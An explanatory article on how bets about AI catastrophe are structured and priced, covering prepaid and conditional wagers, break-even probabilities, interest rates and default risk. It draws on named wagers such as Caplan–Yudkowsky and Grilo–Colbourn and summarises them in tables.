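# Bets on AI catastrophe: how to structure, size, word and secure them, and what they show

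## Why an ordinary bet on catastrophe does not work

A bet on AI catastrophe is a wager on whether artificial intelligence will kill humanity, or take control of the future from humans, before a fixed date. The pessimist, who bets that it will, expects companies to build a superintelligence, a system far better than any human at nearly every mental task, and doubts that anyone will be able to control it. The optimist, who bets that it won't, finds the idea far-fetched or even silly. Since 2017, people on both sides have staked sums from $100 to $200,000 on this question or a related one, such as how fast the American economy will grow.

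### Stake, odds and break-even probability

On 19 May 2025, Vasco Grilo, who writes on a web forum for the effective altruism movement, and David Manheim, a forecaster with a strong track record, made an ordinary bet on unemployment in the United States. Grilo (2025) published the terms in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*. Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organisation of Manheim's choice if the average monthly rate for 2027 is above 8%. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to an organisation of Grilo's choice. A bettor's stake is what he gives up if he loses, and the ratio of the two stakes is the odds, here 2 to 1.

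The odds of a bet determine the probability of winning at which each side breaks even. Let *p* be the probability Manheim assigns to high unemployment. He wins $2,000 with probability *p* and loses $1,000 with probability 1 − *p*, so he breaks even on average when 2,000*p* = 1,000(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 1/3. The bet is worth taking for him only if he thinks high unemployment is more likely than that. Grilo risks twice what he can win, so he needs a probability of winning above 2/3. In general, a bettor's break-even probability is their own stake divided by the sum of the two stakes. The two sides' thresholds are easy to confuse, and Grilo's post at first gave 1/3 as his own until a reader pointed out the mistake.

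Both men can expect to gain only if Manheim puts the chance of high unemployment above one third and Grilo puts it below. Manheim wrote that he thought the terms were close to fair, so his own estimate was presumably close to one third. His second reason for betting was that the money would be worth more to him if he turned out to be right.

The simple calculation ignores this, treating a dollar as equally valuable whichever way the bet goes. Let *v* be the value of a dollar won relative to a dollar lost. At Manheim's odds, the break-even probability is then 1/(1 + 2*v*), which is one third when *v* = 1. If a dollar were worth 1.5 times as much to him in a slump, the break-even probability would fall to one quarter, and he could sensibly bet on something he thought fairly unlikely. But if winnings kept only a tenth of their value, he would need a probability above five sixths.

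### A winner who cannot collect

If the same bet were about human extinction by 2030 instead of unemployment, the pessimist could not gain from it. If she were wrong, she would pay $1,000. If she were right, she and the optimist would both be dead, so his $2,000 would be worth nothing to her. Her break-even probability is therefore 1. Even if she were 99% sure of extinction, she would lose $10 on average by taking the bet. Better odds would not help, because even $2 million would be worthless to her once she was dead.

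The optimist, by contrast, collects if he is right and never has to pay if he is wrong. He can therefore offer odds of a million to one without risking anything, so the offer is not evidence of how confident he is.

A catastrophe that leaves survivors raises much the same problem. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a winner trying to find the debtor after banks and communications have failed, to collect money that may no longer buy anything. The essay also raises the problem of timing. A pessimist who bets on collapse by 2030 loses the bet even if the collapse comes in 2032.

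One possible way around this is to bet on an early warning sign, so that the winner is still alive to collect. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu tried something like this in April 2022 with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, a reply to a post whose author saw a better than 30% chance that dangerous AI was three to seven years away. They listed seven milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that can reliably load and unload a dishwasher. They offered to bet that at most one of the seven would happen, either by the start of 2026 at even odds or by the start of 2030 at 3 to 1 in their own favour.

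The other side could win without anyone dying, but commenters still objected that "money is worth nothing to the dead" and worth very little to people who expect to be dead soon. A pessimist who wins some months before the end has hardly any time to spend the money, and it may come too late to help prevent the catastrophe. In the 2030 version, a taker also had to risk three dollars for each dollar he could win, which pays off on average only if his chance of winning is above three quarters. One commenter calculated that even a surviving winner would have tied up his stake for eight years for a return of 33%, less than he could expect from an index fund. Another concluded that, at these odds, a lack of takers would be poor evidence against short timelines.

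The objection has force, but it was too sweeping for this bet. Two people took the bet, and both sceptics conceded during 2023, years before either deadline, when money was still as useful as ever. If a milestone arrives long before any danger, the winner can enjoy the prize, but the bet is no longer about catastrophe. Barnett himself stressed the "huge gap" he saw between good scores on a few tests and AI that reshapes the economy.

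Money may also lose its value if AI goes well. If a benign superintelligence made most goods abundant, an extra thousand dollars would buy little that people didn't already have. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the prospect of either explosive growth from AI that serves human aims or extinction from AI that does not would raise the real interest rate, the yearly return on money after inflation. People who expect to be very rich or dead have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them a higher return. A dollar in 2030 is therefore worth little to someone who expects superintelligence soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly.

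### Why people want such bets anyway

The usual argument for betting is that people who make careless claims lose money. In 2012 the public editor of the *New York Times* criticised the election forecaster Nate Silver for offering to bet on his own forecast. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied in *A bet is a tax on bullshit* (2012) that the paper should go further and bet part of Silver's salary on the election. It would use the odds his model implied and choose a side at random, so that he would have an incentive to be accurate but no interest in who won.

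*Betting*, a reference page on LessWrong, says that when someone offers you a bet that looks profitable given your beliefs, you should either take it or change your beliefs. Writing the terms also forces both sides to work out exactly what they expect to happen. The page allows exceptions, such as when you doubt that the other side will pay. A bet on extinction with payment at the end must be another exception, since the pessimist can turn it down at any odds without changing her beliefs.

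The economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen have argued for years over how far the rule should go. Caplan thinks scholars should be ashamed not to bet publicly on their views, while Cowen fears that such an obligation would tax ideas. In *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan answers that it taxes people who think out loud and then refuse to back down when listeners offer constructive criticism. Cowen would rather look at people's investment portfolios, which he regards as their real bets. Caplan objects that a portfolio reflects views on only a narrow range of questions, tightly bundled together.

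The two have issued much the same challenge about AI. Caplan writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years. He thinks people who took their pessimism seriously would obviously do so.

In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen tells people worried about AI to bet through the stock market by spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that gain value when share prices fall. He suspects that those who decline believe, deep down, that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

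Cowen argues that many of the bad scenarios include a period of great alarm when the holder of a put could sell at a profit, well before everyone dies. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, with a smaller chance that it kills everyone. On that view, prices may rise until very near the end, and the puts expire worthless one after another. The newsletter Slow Boring adds that people worried about AI safety have mostly given its writer bullish investment advice. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and some recommend call options on index funds, which pay off if the market climbs quickly. The disagreement is largely about whether prices would fall early enough for put holders to profit, and the answer matters a good deal in judging whether refusing to buy puts shows that someone doesn't believe in the danger.

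### Paying the pessimist first

The basic fix is to reverse the order of payment. In a prepaid bet, the optimist pays at the start, so the pessimist can spend the money before any catastrophe. If humanity is still around on the agreed date, she repays a larger sum, adjusted for inflation. If not, she owes nothing. Caplan summarizes this as "The optimist prepays the pessimist." Each side gets money when it expects to be able to use it, and nobody has to collect a debt after a catastrophe. The fix helps the pessimist only if she spends the money early enough to benefit from it. It also shifts the risk of nonpayment to the optimist, who must wait years for a repayment that the pessimist may be unable or unwilling to make. Whether the bet is a good deal for either of them depends on its price, which reflects interest rates as much as the risk of catastrophe.

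### The main wagers, 2017 to 2026

The later prepaid bets follow the model of one made in January 2017. Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 2030. The wording favors Caplan, the optimist, because the world has not ended if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth.

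Greg Colbourn has since taken the pessimist's side three times. The first was a bet with Grilo (2024), described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn told Grilo he thought human-level AI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Grilo's prepayment went to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. The second was a conditional gift. A forum user called bruce made a donation, and Colbourn promised gifts in return if more than a billion people are alive when they fall due. In *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, bruce (2025) shared a template so that others could copy the idea. The third is a bet with Caplan, who announced it in his newsletter, *Bet On It*, on 21 April 2026. Caplan noted that he now stands to double his money in under four years, compared with about thirteen for his bet with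 Yudkowsky.

The largest wager is about economic growth, not extinction. In *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others stake $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year. His side breaks even in expectation at a 20% chance of winning (60,000/300,000). The parties rely on one another's reputations instead of having a third party hold the stakes.

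In four of the seven arrangements in the table, the optimist pays up front. The other three pay out at the end, on events that both sides can expect to survive.

| Date | Parties | Sums | Event | Settlement | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Caplan (optimist), Yudkowsky (pessimist) | $100 prepaid; $200 back, inflation-adjusted | AI outside human control ends the world | 1 January 2030 | Open |
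| April 2022 | Barnett and Besiroglu against Tomás B. and Nathan Helm-Burger | $500 against $500 (2026); $500 against Helm-Burger's $1,500 (2030) | At least two of seven AI milestones | 1 January 2026; 1 January 2030 | Barnett conceded in March 2023, Besiroglu in December 2023 |
| June 2024 | Grilo (optimist), Colbourn (pessimist) | €10,000 prepaid to PauseAI; €20,000 back, inflation-adjusted | AI kills everyone by the end of 2027; repayment due if Colbourn or an heir is alive | January 2028 | Open |
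| March 2025 | bruce (optimist), Colbourn (pessimist) | $5,000 donated to PauseAI US; gifts of $3,125 and $4,375 in return, inflation-adjusted | Gifts due only if more than 1 billion humans are alive | July 2026; January 2028 | First gift fell due in July 2026, payment unconfirmed; second pending |
| May 2025 | Grilo against Manheim | $2,000 against $1,000, as donations | Average US unemployment above 8% in 2027 | January 2028 | Open |
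| April 2026 | Caplan (optimist), Colbourn (pessimist) | $250 prepaid; $500 back, inflation-adjusted | Same terms as in 2017 | 1 January 2030 | Open |
| August 2026 | MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen against Moll and Ho | $60,000 against $240,000, inflation-adjusted | US output per person at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033 | Early 2034, or as soon as the growth occurs | Open |

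## Paying the pessimist first: the structure and its price

The idea of paying the pessimist in advance predates all the wagers on AI. Yudkowsky proposed a version in gold on LessWrong in August 2007. Someone who expected a late apocalypse would pay someone who expected an early one an ounce a year for ten years. The pessimist would pay back two ounces a year for the next ten years, if gold was still worth anything.

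The economist Garett Jones described a simpler deal on Econlib (2012), which he called an "uninsurance policy". The pessimist collects money in advance, as an insurer does, but pays out only if things turn out fine. Jones suggested that for each dollar she receives, she should repay $2 after twelve years if she can offer collateral (property the optimist can take if she doesn't pay), and maybe $4 if she can't. If $2 is fair when repayment is certain, $4 is fair when the optimist expects to be repaid only half the time. Jones thought the hard part would be convincing the optimist that she would repay at all.

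### Three bets, step by step

The 2017 bet took effect when Yudkowsky received Caplan's $100, which had to happen before 1 February. Yudkowsky can spend the money however he likes. On 1 January 2030, if AI hasn't ended the world, he owes Caplan $200, increased in line with US consumer prices since the bet began. If prices have risen by 40%, for example, he will owe $280. Under the terms Caplan published, if the price index disappears or becomes unreliable, the two men will agree on another measure or let a third party choose one. If Caplan dies before 2030, his heirs collect. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt only if that person inherited more than $200 from him.

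Grilo paid his €10,000 directly to PauseAI, not to Colbourn. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US consumer price inflation between April 2024 and December 2027. The payment is due in January 2028. Because the adjustment follows US prices, Grilo will get back a little less than twice his purchasing power if inflation is higher in the euro area than in the United States. In December 2027, he will decide whether the money goes to him or to an organisation. He leans towards an organisation, because he would lose 10% to tax if he took it himself. If he has died or can't decide, the money goes to the last organisation he named, currently The Humane League, an animal welfare charity.

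Caplan had already paid Colbourn the $250 when he announced their bet on 21 April (Caplan 2026). He described the terms as the ones Yudkowsky had accepted. Like Yudkowsky, Colbourn must repay twice the prepayment, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. But he has far less time to repay than Yudkowsky did, which makes the second bet much more expensive for the pessimist.

### What the optimist needs to break even

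Suppose the optimist prepays one dollar and is due *F* dollars after *T* years. *F* is the repayment multiple, the inflation-adjusted sum repaid divided by the sum prepaid. Two things can stop him from getting it. The catastrophe may happen, with probability *p*. Or humanity may survive and the pessimist may still fail to pay, with probability *d*, the default risk. His chance of repayment is therefore (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and on average he can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*F*. If he had invested the dollar at a real interest rate *r* instead, he would have (1 + *r*)^*T*. He breaks even when the two are equal:

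(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*F* = (1 + *r*)^*T*

If the left side is larger, he gains by betting.

In the 2017 bet, *F* is 2 and *T* is 13. At a real rate of 5.5% a year, a dollar grows to 1.055^13, or about $2.01, in 13 years. The two sides then balance only if *p* and *d* are both zero, so Caplan would gain nothing even if he were certain of repayment. Caplan therefore called the wager primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought rates that high were highly unlikely, though still vastly more likely than doomsday.

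At a lower interest rate, Caplan could accept a much higher risk of never being repaid. Chow and colleagues give a real rate of 1.6% on 30-year US government debt at the end of 2022. At that rate, a dollar grows to only $1.23 in thirteen years, and he could accept a 39% risk.

Before he paid, Grilo calculated how likely repayment had to be for the bet to match his usual investment. He keeps his savings in a global stock fund, and global stocks earned about 5% a year after inflation between 1900 and 2022. At that rate, his €10,000 would grow by a factor of 1.05^3.67, or 1.20, over the 3.67 years until repayment. The bet would double it if repaid, so he needs at least a 60% chance of repayment (1.20/2) and can accept a 40% chance that either catastrophe or default stops the payment. Grilo puts the risk of human extinction at about one in ten million a year, so by his estimate nearly all of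 that 40% can be risk of default.

Grilo expected to realise 90% of the potential benefits and valued his gain at €8,000, the difference between €18,000 and the €10,000 he had paid. This leaves out the roughly €2,000 the fund would have earned him in the meantime. By his own 5% benchmark, the gain is closer to €6,000.

Caplan's second bet runs for 3.70 years and has the same multiple, so at 5% he too can accept a 40% chance of losing his money.

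We can compare the prices of bets of different lengths by setting *p* and *d* to zero and solving for *r*. The result, *F*^(1/*T*) − 1, is the yearly real return that the optimist earns if he is repaid, and the yearly real rate that the pessimist pays. The last three columns of the table give the largest total chance of non-repayment, from catastrophe or default, that the optimist can accept if his money could otherwise earn 1.6%, 5% or 5.5%.

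| Bet | Years | Multiple | Yearly real rate | Limit at 1.6% | Limit at 5% | Limit at 5.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | 13.0 | 2 | 5.5% | 39% | 6% | 0% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | 3.67 | 2 | 20.8% | 47% | 40% | 39% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | 3.70 | 2 | 20.6% | 47% | 40% | 39% |

Colbourn is paying nearly four times Yudkowsky's 2017 yearly rate. At Yudkowsky's rate, Colbourn would owe Caplan about $305 in 2030 instead of $500. The gifts he promised bruce in March 2025 also work out at between 20% and 21% a year, so this seems to be his usual rate. He told commenters that he would have been more comfortable with five years for the bet with Grilo, but had made an exception to get the bet made. Doubling the money over five years would have cost him about 15% a year.

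### Whether the chance of catastrophe matters to the optimist

The formula assumes that the optimist will be able to use the investment on the right-hand side. But if AI kills everyone in 2027, Grilo will be unable to use either his stock fund or the payment Colbourn promised. If the optimist would otherwise save the money until the same date, the right-hand side also needs a factor of (1 − *p*). The factor then cancels, leaving (1 − *d*)*F* = (1 + *r*)^*T*.

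An optimist who would otherwise save the money can therefore ignore the chance of extinction and consider only whether the pessimist will pay and what he could earn elsewhere. Caplan came close to this point when he wrote that he would have offered Yudkowsky the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect whatever the cause. For Grilo, who planned to donate the money in 2028 either way, the 40% is the highest default risk he can accept. The chance of catastrophe matters to an optimist only if the bet makes him give up something he could have had before then, such as a holiday or a donation this year.

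Being paid first matters a great deal to a pessimist, provided that she uses the money early. Suppose she always keeps her word and values a dollar now the same as a dollar at the deadline. If she receives $1 now, owes *F* dollars at the deadline, and puts the chance that she will never have to repay at *p*, her expected repayment is (1 − *p*)*F*. With a multiple of 2, she gains if *p* is above one half. Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay Grilo at about 50%, which makes his expected repayment about €10,000, the amount PauseAI received. Grilo added that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, so Colbourn expected to lose a little money.

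The same 50% threshold is much harder to reach in four years than in thirteen. If the risk is constant from year to year, reaching it takes about 5% a year under the 2017 bet and about 17% a year under the 2026 bet. Caplan argues that pessimists should still like the new terms because AI has advanced much faster since 2017 than most people expected. On these assumptions, faster progress must have more than tripled the yearly risk for the 2026 bet to be as attractive as the 2017 one.

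The price protects neither side against a third possibility, in which AI goes well and the economy booms. In a standard model that Chow and colleagues use, real interest rates rise from 3% to 31% if everyone knows that economic growth will rise from 2% to 30% a year. At that rate, a dollar grows to $2.72 in 3.7 years, so Caplan would have done better to invest his $250, even if Colbourn repaid him in full.

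### The objection that it is only a loan

The economist Scott Sumner raised this objection in the comments on Caplan's 2017 post and asked whether the end of the world would excuse him from paying off his mortgage. He accepted that two prominent intellectuals might want to put their predictions on record in a way that people would notice, but thought the bet was otherwise just a loan.

iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* spells out the equivalence. A prepayment of $100 against $200 in ten years is a loan at 7.18% a year with all the interest deferred to the end. Some banks offer something similar, a balloon loan, in which the borrower repays the principal in one lump on the final date. These loans are risky for the lender. If an ordinary borrower defaults halfway through, the lender has at least recovered some of the money, but a balloon lender may have recovered almost nothing. Most lenders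 therefore insist on a mortgage over land. The post ends with the tentative suggestion that people who think the world will end soon should take out a mortgage that defers as much as possible.

Suppose the pessimist can borrow from a bank for *T* years at a real rate *i*. For each dollar she borrows, she expects to repay (1 − *p*)(1 + *i*)^*T* to the bank or (1 − *p*)*F* to the optimist. Both amounts include the factor (1 − *p*), so whichever is cheaper when *p* is 10% is also cheaper when *p* is 90%. This makes the objection strong, because her fear of catastrophe affects how much she should want to borrow but gives her no reason to prefer the optimist to the bank. She should choose the bet only if the bank would charge her more than the bet's yearly rate.

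Zach Stein-Perlman, a commenter on Grilo's post, concluded that the bet was bad by Colbourn's own standards. Colbourn could instead have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI, and paid back about €15,000 after four years. The loan's interest rate would have been roughly 11% a year before inflation, compared with 21% on top of inflation for the bet. Stein-Perlman thought the market for four-year personal loans was the right guide to the price of such a bet.

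Colbourn's best answer was that banks wouldn't lend to him. He owned property and other investments, but his only income was a small, irregular one from renting out a house, and a bank had already turned him down for a mortgage. Someone who can't borrow at ordinary rates can't take out a cheaper loan instead of making the bet.

He could, however, borrow against his cryptocurrency through Aave, an automated lending platform. He was paying about 10% a year there, with no guarantee that the rate would stay below 15%, and he ran some risk of losing his collateral. On Colbourn's own figures, such loans are much cheaper than the bet, though he thought they might not be. Over 3.67 years, a loan of €10,000 grows to about €14,200 at 10% and €16,700 at 15%, while Grilo is due €20,000 plus inflation. The bet costs Colbourn more but requires no collateral, whereas Aave can sell a borrower's deposit if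 its value falls too far. Part of the 21% pays Grilo for going without security.

Stein-Perlman also suggested a way to borrow through the stock market. An investor with $20,000 in shares could sell them, keep $10,000 in cash, and use the other $10,000 plus $10,000 of borrowed money to buy $20,000 of shares again. She would have the same investments as before and $10,000 to spend. Colbourn replied that a 50% fall in prices would bring a margin call, a demand from the lender for more money, and that the borrowing fees could be high. A fall that large would wipe out the $10,000 of her own money still in the market.

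Colbourn also answered that he expected his investments to more than double by the deadline if humanity survived. He held stakes in start-ups and cryptocurrency, and one big success among ten start-ups would be enough. The bet let him fund PauseAI without selling any of these investments. If he is right about the returns, he can repay Grilo and still make a profit, but most of it will come from the start-ups. Someone who thinks AI is harmless should also be glad to borrow at 21% if they hold the same investments and expect the same returns.

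He also thought money for campaigning was worth far more now than later. He would much rather PauseAI had $10,000 in 2024 than $19,000 at the end of 2027. If the extra money helps to prevent or even delay the catastrophe, a yearly rate of 21% is cheap. This explains why he would pay so much to get the money early, but a cheaper loan would have served PauseAI equally well. Colbourn's major motivation, by his own account, was to show publicly that he meant what he said, which a bank loan couldn't do.

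Grilo pointed out that a pessimist doesn't have to choose between bank loans and the bet. She should borrow from banks until their terms are as bad as the bet's, then take the bet as well. If the bet is better than nothing and she refuses it because loans are cheaper, she should be borrowing more. This is a fair reply for someone who has used up her cheap credit, but it doesn't help someone who turns to an optimist before a bank.

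The loan objection also limits what anyone can learn from the price. The economist Robin Hanson responded to Yudkowsky's 2007 scheme by pointing out that interest rates reflect both how much people prefer to have things early and how likely they think it is that they will have to pay later. He saw no easy way to separate the two, and Yudkowsky accepted the criticism. When a forum user brought Jones's proposal to the same site in *[link] Betting on bad futures*, a commenter recalled that Hanson had "kinda killed it". Yudkowsky still made his bet with Caplan less than five years later.

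A larger multiple makes interest a smaller share of the price, so the bet depends more on the pessimist's beliefs, but it also increases what she would save by borrowing elsewhere. If she had to repay ten times the prepayment after four years, she would need to be at least 90% sure of catastrophe to break even, again valuing a dollar now and a dollar later equally. But the yearly rate would be 78%, and anyone with access to ordinary credit should refuse, however frightened she is.

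A much smaller bet avoids the problem by adding a condition. A commenter on Caplan's post, under the name entirelyuseless, wrote that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008. Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values and the world survives. If nobody ever builds one, Yudkowsky keeps the $10, which no bank would allow with a loan.

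### Setting the repayment aside or spending it

A pessimist who can't borrow elsewhere can end up with less to spend before the deadline if she saves to repay the bet. Someone with €20,000 in savings who accepts Colbourn's terms receives €10,000. If she sets aside €20,000 so that she can pay in 2028, she has €10,000 left to spend before then. Without the bet she could have spent €20,000.

Commenters on Grilo's post attributed this objection to Yudkowsky, who had pressed it on Colbourn. In their version, Colbourn would do better to give PauseAI a sum now than to lock up twice that sum, "which you will never see again", to give PauseAI the same amount. The locked money is useless to him if the catastrophe happens and goes to Grilo if it doesn't.

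Investing the reserve only reduces the problem. At 5% a year, she needs to set aside €16,700 to have €20,000 in time, which is still more than she received. She comes out ahead only if a reserve of less than €10,000 can grow to €20,000 by the deadline, which takes a real return above the bet's implied interest rate of 21% a year. Stein-Perlman similarly said that the arrangement could benefit a pessimist only if she spent her money before the debt fell due, or if she was really betting on high investment returns.

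If the pessimist plans to spend everything, the optimist can foresee that she won't be able to repay. A commenter on *[link] Betting on bad futures* argued that an optimist will never lend to a pessimist, knowing that she will have spent all her money by the date on which she expects the world to end. Another commenter added that belief in imminent doom is evidence that a person is a bad credit risk. In the formula, the default risk *d* tends to rise with the pessimist's own estimate of *p*, so the optimist has to ask for a higher multiple. On Grilo's figures, a default risk of 50% would require a multiple of 2.4, and one of 80% would require about 6.

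The risk can also change after the money changes hands. In 2017 a reader named Sam warned Caplan that Yudkowsky's creditworthiness was probably connected with his devotion to his thesis, and that Caplan would want to reassess it as the danger from AI became clearer, but by then Caplan would already have paid.

Sasha, another commenter on Grilo's post, thought it could be rational for a pessimist to default on purpose. If she thinks the world is almost certainly doomed, money that might help save it could matter more to her than a couple of years with a bad reputation. Colbourn rejected this. He wrote that only an "immoral sociopath" who didn't care what others thought would behave that way, and that the habit of "burning the commons for short term gain" had created the danger from AI. He also put the chance of doom at maybe 60%, well short of certainty. Grilo had considered the possibility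 of deliberate default too. He expected the world to look about as risky in 2028 as it did in 2024, so he thought Colbourn would be no more desperate then and would pay.

Colbourn's lower estimate suggests a way between the two extremes. He planned to keep about half his wealth for more than five years, because he thought humanity had about a 50% chance of lasting that long. Someone who keeps savings for a future she thinks may well happen can repay out of those savings, without holding a separate reserve or ruining herself by the deadline.

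But a pessimist who has the savings could use them directly. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Colbourn could donate €10,000 of his own, and that if he couldn't find €10,000 now, Grilo should worry about whether Colbourn could find €20,000 later. Drawing on savings is also cheaper. At a 5% return, taking out €10,000 in 2024 leaves the saver about €12,000 poorer in 2028, compared with €20,000 under the bet. Twelve years earlier, a reader of Jones's post on Econlib had made a similar objection, that a pessimist who could borrow only as much as her net worth could sell everything and spend the proceeds instead.

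Gwern, another reader of that post, answered that a homeowner needs somewhere to live until the apocalypse. A mortgage lets her raise money and keep her home, which a sale would not. For the same reason, a prepaid bet is most useful to a pessimist whose wealth is in things that are hard to sell or borrow against, such as a house or shares in a private company, or who expects to earn well in future. Colbourn fits this description quite closely, since he had start-up investments and a rental house, which he said he could sell in the worst case to pay off a bet.

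### A year's grace to earn the money back

One proposed solution to the lock-up problem is to let the pessimist pay a year after the deadline. She can then spend everything she has before the date she expects the catastrophe. If it doesn't come, she goes back to work and earns the repayment. Commenters on *[link] Betting on bad futures* had already relied on this idea in 2012, arguing that even if the pessimist had no money left, she would still have her skills. One of the commenters noted, however, that she could also declare bankruptcy.

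If Colbourn could pay Grilo in January 2029 instead of January 2028, repaying double would cost him 16% a year instead of 21%. To still earn 21%, Grilo would have to ask for about €24,200.

In a bet on extinction, a year's grace between the deadline and repayment is worth the same in money as extending the deadline by a year. Suppose the deadline is the end of 2027, repayment is due in January 2029, and everyone dies in June 2028. The pessimist has officially lost the bet, but nobody is left to collect from her. She pays only if humanity survives until January 2029, as she would if the deadline had been a year later.

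With a year's grace, she learns at the end of 2027 that she has lost and must start saving, whereas with an extension she can keep hoping to win until the last day. The grace period should therefore make repayment more likely if surviving to the deadline has changed her mind. It may not if she thinks the catastrophe is just running late, because she will then expect to be dead before the new payment date too, and have the same reasons to spend what she earns.

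Even a pessimist who intends to pay can repay only what she can save in a year. Someone who can save $10,000 a year can safely accept a prepayment of $5,000 at a multiple of 2. Sasha suggested repayment in instalments, which would allow larger sums but leave the optimist exposed for longer. Instalments would also suit a pessimist who lives on her wages better than one who, like Colbourn, relies on investments, because the second would have to keep those investments past the date when she expects them to become worthless.

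None of this matters much for the $500 that Colbourn owes Caplan. But Colbourn had also told commenters on Grilo's post that he would accept prepayments of up to $250,000. If he took the full amount on the same terms, he would have to repay $500,000, adjusted for inflation, and few people could earn that in a year.

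## Other structures: conditional bets, policy bets, renewable contracts and markets

A prepaid bet leaves the pessimist in debt if the world survives, and much of its price is interest. Some bettors have tried making the debt depend on whether anyone builds the dangerous technology. Others would bet on laws that might prevent the catastrophe, or settle every few years before the outcome is known. Public prediction markets let anyone trade on extinction, but their prices are much less informative than they seem.

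### A debt that depends on the technology

Yudkowsky's $10 bet of 2008 began in the comments on his post *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*. A reader called Unknown, who later went by entirelyuseless, predicted that someone other than Yudkowsky would design a superintelligent AI without considering "Friendliness" at all (Yudkowsky's term for making an AI safe and good for people), and that the world wouldn't end. Yudkowsky offered to take $10 immediately and pay $1,000 if all of that came true. Unknown posted him the money, along with a means of proving his identity later if he won. Unknown admitted that Yudkowsky's willingness to bet had moved him very slightly towards Yudkowsky's view.

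Let *s* be the probability that someone builds such an AI, and *p* the probability that it then destroys the world. Yudkowsky's expected payment is 1,000 × *s*(1 − *p*) dollars. Ignoring interest, he gains on average if *s*(1 − *p*) is below 1%. If *s* is 50%, for example, he gains on average if *p* is above 98%.

Interest matters much less here than in the bets with Caplan and Grilo, because the repayment multiple is 100 instead of 2. Unknown imagined winning 20 or 30 years later. At 5% a year, his $10 would grow to about $34 in 25 years, so a 3.4% chance of collecting would make the bet worthwhile. He later put his chance of winning within the next decade at 10%.

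But the bet's price depends on *s* as well as *p*, so the bet doesn't isolate the disagreement about danger. Someone who gave superintelligence only a 0.5% chance of ever arriving should take Yudkowsky's side, even if he thought it would be harmless. The two sides could fix this by choosing a date and returning the $10 if nobody had built such an AI by then. Yudkowsky's expected gain would then be *s* × [10 − 1,000(1 − *p*)], which is positive only if *p* is above 99%, whatever *s* is.

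The 2008 bet has no such date, and LessWrong's *Bets Registry* lists it under "decided eventually". The only other bet in that category is also conditional. Robin Hanson and Joshua Fox will settle it once machines with general intelligence have most of the world's computing power, according to whether those machines are emulations of human brains or designs made from scratch. They linked their $3,000 stake to the S&P 500, so it should keep pace with the American stock market however long they wait.

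A conditional bet is hard to settle if the bettors can't agree whether the technology has arrived. A commenter, Ben Jones, asked Unknown what would count as an AI and how long the world had to last afterwards. Unknown suggested a system clearly more intelligent than any human. He thought a week would be long enough, because Yudkowsky seemed to believe that the AI could take over in that time.

Another reader wondered how Unknown would prove that the designers had ignored Friendliness. That has become harder to prove since 2008, because the leading AI companies now employ safety researchers. If one of these companies built a misaligned superintelligence and the world survived, Yudkowsky could say that its designers had paid some attention to Friendliness. When Unknown restated the bet in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post, he required only that the AI be "nonaligned", and under that wording he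 would win in this scenario.

A third reader promised to pay $1,000, out of gratitude, if he was still alive and relatively free several weeks after the release of an unfriendly superintelligence. Someone replied that the promise would generate information only if he sold it to the highest bidder. A bidder who paid $50 for it would have to think there was at least a 5% chance of collecting, so the winning bid would give a lower limit on the winner's estimate of *s*(1 − *p*).

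### Betting on protective policy

Simon Lermen suggests that pessimists bet on laws and treaties that would make survival more likely, or at least delay the danger. His examples include a federal moratorium on data centers before 2030 and a meaningful agreement between the United States and China on the most advanced AI. A pessimist who bets that the moratorium will pass wins if it does, and she then expects to live long enough to use the money. She loses money if it fails, in which case she expects to die sooner.

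Suppose a moratorium trades at 10%, so that a $100 stake returns $1,000 if it passes. A trader who values every dollar equally needs to think the chance is above 10% to buy. If a dollar is worth twice as much to the pessimist when the moratorium passes, she breaks even at a probability of 100/(100 + 2 × 900), or 5.3%, so she can outbid people who think the moratorium is somewhat more likely than she does. She doesn't need to find an optimist about AI, since anyone with a view on what Congress will do can take the other side. Because she pays her stake at the start, nobody has to trust her to repay a debt.

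But she has this advantage only if she would otherwise have saved the $100. If she would have given it to a campaign this year, she gives up the same thing whether or not the moratorium later passes. Her break-even probability is then 10% again, or higher if a dollar does more good now than it will later. One of Lermen's commenters made the related point that the bet locks up money a pessimist could have used to support her own efforts.

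Another commenter thought money for AI safety might be worth most when decent laws pass or narrowly fail. On this view, further donations achieve little if excellent laws pass, because humanity is then safe, or if nothing comes close to passing, because humanity is then doomed. A pessimist who doesn't know which of these cases a moratorium would fall under can't tell which side of the bet to take.

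Lermen was thinking mainly of money that people spend on themselves, which would keep its value if a law shut AI down. That answers the objection for a selfish bettor, though not for someone like Colbourn, who wanted money for campaigning. Even to a selfish bettor, money might come to matter much less, because a pause could give researchers time to build a superintelligence that served everyone.

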